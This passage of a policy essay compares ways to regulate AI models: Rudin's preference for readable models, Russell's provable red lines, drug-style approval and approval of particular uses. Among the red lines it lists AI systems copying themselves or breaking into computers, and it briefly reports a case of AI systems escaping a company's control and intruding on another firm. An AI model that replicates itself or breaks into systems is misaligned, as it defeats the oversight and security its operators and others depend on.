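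The regulator would also have to define "equally accurate". Suppose a bank tests a neural network and a decision tree on the same 2,000 past loans, and exactly one of them is right on 10% of the loans. Chance alone could shift the measured difference in accuracy by about 1.4 percentage points either way. The bank would need about 8,600 loans to have an 80% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that two equally accurate models are within one percentage point of each other. It would need about 860,000 to show that they are within a tenth of a point, but the FICO dataset covered only about 10,000 applications.

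Many comparisons will therefore be inconclusive, and the outcome will depend on who bears the burden of proof. The bank will usually have to use the tree if it must show that its network is better, but will usually keep the network if the regulator must show that the tree is as good.

With a margin of one point, a lender that decides 100,000 applications a year could make up to 1,000 more mistakes by using the tree, which would harm wrongly refused applicants and the lender itself. The regulator must also choose the measure of accuracy, because a model can rank patients as well as the seizure card does and still give worse risk percentages. Rudin warns that developers reuse models, for example by applying one built for bail decisions to parole, so the regulator would need a new comparison for each use.

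This rule would favour the seizure scorecard. A hospital that preferred a neural network would have to show that the network outperformed the scorecard when given the same findings from the neurologist. A network that reads the raw brain recording would probably be exempt, because Rudin limits the rule to tables of data with uncertain outcomes. The collision-avoidance network would probably be exempt too, because its engineers calculated a correct answer for each situation. A company could still sell a language model, but a bank could not use one to judge a table of credit records if a scorecard did equally well.

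### Proof before release

Russell, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, also spoke at one of the Senate forums. In *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023), he argues that developers should have to demonstrate rigorously to regulators that their systems are safe before releasing them. He accepts that "safe" is too vague to prove, so he would begin with "red lines", or obviously unacceptable behaviours, and require developers to prove that a system will not copy itself, break into other computers, reveal classified information or defame real people. Any system that crossed a red line would have to come off the market immediately. Every copy of an open-source system would have to register itself and contain code that lets the regulator shut it down.

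He applied the same principle in his testimony five months earlier, *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (2023), where he says providers must show that a system meets specified safety criteria before they sell or deploy it. He also proposes licensing developers, registering their systems and withdrawing any system that behaves unacceptably. He thinks licensing need not be a heavy burden, since about 50,000 restaurants open in the United States every year even though each needs about ten permits.

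Compliance is easier to prove for some red lines than for others. Whether a statement is defamatory depends on whether it is false, so proving that a model never defames anyone would require the facts about everyone it might mention. Self-replication depends partly on the computer that runs the model. Engineers might be able to prove, without understanding the model, that this computer never sends out the file containing the model's weights. But the proof would cover only the parts of the computer they had verified. NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy* reports that Russell cites OpenAI's loss of control over AI systems that broke into the company Hugging Face.

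The World Economic Forum (2025) describes registration, licensing and certification as ways to enforce red lines in advance, but also reports doubts about whether compliance is technically feasible. It says certification could require a safety case. A safety case can rest on weaker evidence than a proof, so requiring one instead of a proof would give language models a better chance of approval.

According to CHAI's summary, Judge, Nitzberg and Russell suggest keeping the tradition of expert agencies and adding concentrated authority, compulsory disclosure of training data and modelling, and the power to intervene quickly. These powers would help contain opaque models while researchers worked on provably safe ones. The agency would still have to decide which opaque models could stay in use in the meantime.

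Critics can fairly object that a strict demand for proof would ban general-purpose models in practice, because nobody can yet prove that a language model will never write something forbidden. Russell answered in 2023 that providers of nuclear power, aircraft and medicines face the same demand: "If that's not possible, so be it." He has since become more critical of the technology itself, and in February 2026 he called training language models on vast amounts of text "intrinsically unsafe" and said that adding safety afterwards does not work, according to Mint's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit* (2026). In September he told NDTV that slowing development was like driving towards a cliff at 40 miles per hour instead of 60. He wanted a barrier that a system could pass only after its developer had demonstrated the necessary safety properties.

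Russell therefore accepts the ban, and the disagreement is about whether the danger justifies it. Mint reports that he compared a European limit on nuclear accidents, one in 10 million per year, with the 60% to 70% risk of human extinction estimated by some AI engineers. He concluded that the industry was "off by a factor of 10 to 50 million". That doesn't match the reported figures, since 70% is 7 million times the nuclear limit and even certain extinction would be only 10 million times. The gap would still be enormous if the engineers were right, but their estimates are the opinions of unnamed people, not measurements. Sarah Erfani of the University of Melbourne, on the same panel, did not expect a catastrophe within five years.

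Russell has also described a more flexible standard. In Handelsblatt's *Es ist Zeit, den CEO loszuwerden* (2026), he said that companies must prove their AI safe and beneficial, but that "safe" is much harder to define for AI than for an aircraft. A few weeks later he proposed setting an acceptable level of risk for each type of consequence, as reported in NDTV's *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World*. For common harms such as defamation, developers could then test the model on randomly chosen requests instead of providing a proof. The language model would still fail the standard for catastrophes, because no feasible test could show that the annual risk of one was below one in 10 million.

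Enforcement is hardest for models that anyone can download. In *TI pioneer*, an interview with the Estonian public broadcaster ERR, Russell says the spread of such software can't be stopped and the only solution is a lock built into chips. In the design his 2023 testimony describes, each program would come with a proof of its safety, and the chip would check the proof before running the program. This is the same idea as a proof certificate for a neural network, but it would require new computers around the world, a change Russell calls "a huge lift". *AI red lines*, by the AI industry critic Gary Marcus, quotes an international appeal he signed for governments to agree on enforceable red lines by the end of 2026.

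The seizure scorecard can't copy itself or defame anyone, so it wouldn't cross Russell's red lines even if its risk percentages were wrong. An aviation regulator could write separate red lines for the collision-avoidance network, and verifiers can already prove that the network doesn't cross some of them. Russell's approach would therefore favour models that can be verified, whether or not people can interpret them.

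### Approval like a drug

Russell also cites clinical trials as a model for AI, but says deep learning's opacity makes similar standards hard to apply, according to ITU's *AI Governance Day*. Yet drug regulators approve products that nobody fully understands. Trials showed that lithium helped patients with bipolar disorder, and doctors have prescribed it for decades although researchers still debate how it works.

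Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, identify what makes this kind of approval possible. The power to refuse makes companies follow the agency's testing rules. A company that will need approval for future products also has a reason to keep the agency's trust. The arrangement depends on conditions that drugs usually meet and the most advanced AI models often don't:

| Condition | Drugs | Advanced AI models |
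|---|---|---|
| The product stays the same | Every patient takes the same molecule | Developers and customers can retrain a model or connect it to new tools |
| Tests can measure the main harms | Doctors have studied harms such as liver damage for decades | The worst harms may be ones nobody has imagined |
| The regulator can see the tests | Companies register a drug before testing it on people | Companies decide much of what to disclose |
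| The regulator knows who is responsible | One company applies for approval | One company may build the model and another may put it to use |
| Unapproved products are easy to detect | Insurers and licensed doctors make secret sales difficult | Large training runs need conspicuous amounts of computing power, but small changes to a model do not |
| The danger begins with use | A failed drug can stay on a shelf | Someone may steal or misuse a model before its release |

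Experts can test a model by trying to make it misbehave. Carpenter and Ezell compare such tests to the stress tests that financial regulators ran before the 2008 crisis, which did not include a large enough fall in house prices. An AI test can likewise cover only the dangers its designers think of. Carpenter and Ezell consider the lack of well-established indicators of catastrophic risk perhaps the most important obstacle to drug-style approval.

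Drug regulators often accept a substitute for the outcome that matters, such as a shrinking tumour instead of longer life. Regulators could use AI benchmark scores in a similar way, but only if researchers showed that models with better scores caused less harm in use.

These obstacles may shrink with time. The first federal drug law of this kind, passed in 1906, let the government inspect and remove most drugs but not approve them in advance. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that AI regulators could also begin with lighter rules and learn from them. They acknowledge that severe and possibly irreversible harm could occur before regulators had learned enough.

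The US government has already used a power to remove AI systems. Gilman reports in *Waiting for the AI Chernobyl* that the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 model three days after release because the model could carry out cyberattacks. The government lifted the restrictions a couple of weeks later. Russell told Gilman that the White House had quietly begun to discuss an FDA-like regime with the major AI companies.

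Drug-style approval would favour auditable systems because the agency must be able to identify the product and see the tests. If companies had to register every safety test before running it, a company that tried 20 versions could no longer report only the best result.

The seizure scorecard fits this approval system well, since an inspector can compare its six point values with the approved card and hospitals can measure how many patients have seizures. The collision-avoidance network is also a fixed product, but its failures should be too rare for a trial to measure, so the agency would need simulations and proofs. The language model fits worst, because the product, its uses and its harms are all hard to define.

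### Approval of a use

Konrad and colleagues would avoid part of that problem by approving particular uses of a model. Their first premise is that a model's ability can change sharply between tasks that look similar. They cite a field experiment in which AI helped consultants with many tasks but made them 19 percentage points less likely to solve one complex management problem correctly. An agency might therefore let an office draft letters with a language model but refuse to let a clinic use the same model for diagnosis without a doctor. A named organisation would be responsible for each use.

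Their second premise is the comparison with surgeons described earlier. The two premises lead to their six requirements: a defined use, independent checks, monitoring, accountability, appeals and withdrawal. Each requirement *v*ᵢ counts as 1 if the applicant has met and documented it, and 0 otherwise. The overall result is the lowest of the six:

*V* = min(*v*₁, *v*₂, …, *v*₆)

A system that met five of the six requirements would average 83%, but its *V* would be 0, so the agency would refuse it. Even a system with a *V* of 1 would only qualify for consideration.

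This rule is stricter than it looks. Konrad and colleagues rate five existing areas of regulation as high, medium or low on each of six requirements, and every area has at least one low rating. Medicine and credit are rated low on monitoring, employment on withdrawal, autonomous systems on appeals, and criminal justice on four of the six. If a low rating counted as 0, no system could pass in any of these areas unless the rules governing it improved.

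Konrad and colleagues would refuse approval to AI medical devices with no surveillance plan, and few FDA documents describe a prospective study. The FDA could be more lenient about what counts as adequate monitoring, but the rule's strictness would then depend on that judgment. The other requirements also depend on judgment. For instance, Konrad and colleagues suggest measuring how much of a system's use falls within the approved purpose, and somebody would have to decide whether 95% was enough.

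Their comparison with surgeons has a weakness that follows from their first premise. A surgical exam is useful because someone who can do the tested operations can usually do closely related ones. If a model's ability changes sharply between similar tasks, a hospital learns much less from the model passing an exam, and the tests would have to match the intended use very closely.

A program's mistakes can also harm far more people than a surgeon's. If a surgeon operates on 300 people a year and a bad habit harms 1% of them, three people suffer. At the same rate, a program that reads 3 million scans could harm 30,000. A widely used program can also produce evidence faster, but only if somebody collects it. A surgeon can lose her licence and income, whereas penalties for a program's mistakes have to fall on the organisation responsible for it.

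The comparison shows that opacity alone need not rule out approval, but not that regulators should ignore transparency when they have a choice. No hospital can choose a surgeon whose reasoning anyone can read line by line, but for some predictions a court or a bank can choose a model that transparent. Konrad and colleagues cite research in which a model with two inputs predicted rearrest as well as COMPAS. They use this finding to argue for stronger checks on systems like COMPAS, but it supports Rudin's rule at least as well.

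Under their rule, the scorecard would fail if a hospital used it without checking later outcomes, however easy it was to read. The collision-avoidance network could score highly for independent checks, but its operator would also need to monitor the system and give the people it affects a way to complain. The language model could be approved for narrow uses where someone could check its answers.

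| Design | What the applicant must show | Seizure scorecard | Collision-avoidance network | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rudin's default | No equally accurate readable model is possible | Strongly favoured | Probably exempt | Exempt for writing text, but not for judging tables of data |
| Russell's red lines | Proof that certain behaviours cannot occur | Passes easily | Can pass for exact properties | Refused under a strict demand for proof |
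| Drug-style approval | Results of required tests on a fixed product | Good fit | Needs simulations and proofs as well | Poor fit |
| Approval of a use | All six requirements | Refused without monitoring | Possible with monitoring and a complaints process | Possible for narrow, checkable uses |

### Smaller advantages for auditable systems

A regulator could also reward auditable systems without refusing the others. Faster review is the simplest reward, but it may not change many companies' decisions. Carpenter and Ezell observe that most of the cost of approval comes from the experiments a company must run first, not from the agency's decision. Saving two months of review would matter little to a company that had spent three years on trials.

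Lighter testing would be a stronger incentive, but an agency should waive only the tests that transparency makes unnecessary. For example, a lender that uses a short scorecard need not prove that a separate explanation method matches the model, because the points already show how each score was calculated. The lender still needs to check its predictions against whether borrowers repay. The agency could also ask for fewer documents about the model's design, but should still require reports of errors and harm.

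When buying AI, a government agency could also ask suppliers to submit a readable model alongside any black box, and prefer the readable one if the difference in accuracy was small. Suppose a benefits agency makes 200,000 decisions a year, and a black box gets 10% wrong while a decision tree gets 10.5% wrong. The tree makes 1,000 more mistakes, but claimants may find its mistakes easier to challenge. If appeals correct 10% of the black box's errors, 18,000 remain. Fewer would remain with the tree if appeals corrected more than about 14% of its errors. The agency could run both models on past cases and measure how many mistakes claimants or their advisers find.

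Private insurers might create a similar incentive. Stellar Moments, an unofficial summary of a question session with Russell, reports his example of early household electricity, which often caused fires and electrocutions. Insurers jointly created Underwriters Laboratories to certify products. An AI insurer could charge less for a system whose records it could inspect, but it would first need enough claims data to set the discount.

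### How a preference could go wrong

Any advantage for transparent models gives companies a reason to make a model look transparent. A decision tree with 5,000 leaves has the form of a readable model, but nobody could keep track of it. A company could also feed the output of a black box into a short scorecard as one of its inputs. The FICO data already contained an outside estimate of each applicant's risk, so a readable model could get much of its answer from a hidden calculation. The regulator would need to apply its definition of transparency to the inputs as well. It could also give qualified people new cases, ask them to work out the model's answer within a set time, and reject the model if most of them failed.

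A preference for readable models could also reduce accuracy without anyone noticing. The best readable model may match today's black boxes but fall behind next year's, so the agency would need to repeat the comparison when better models appeared. It should also approve a black box if its greater accuracy would prevent serious harm. Even a small gain in detecting strokes might matter more to patients than being able to read the model.

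Approval can also lead people to stop checking. Carpenter and Ezell report that companies had promised 85 follow-up studies for drugs the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, the companies had fulfilled 26 of those commitments and submitted another eight studies for review. Hospitals that can read every line of a scorecard may feel even less need to follow up. An agency could make approval expire after two years unless the applicant submitted a comparison of predictions with real outcomes, with the same deadline for readable models and black boxes.
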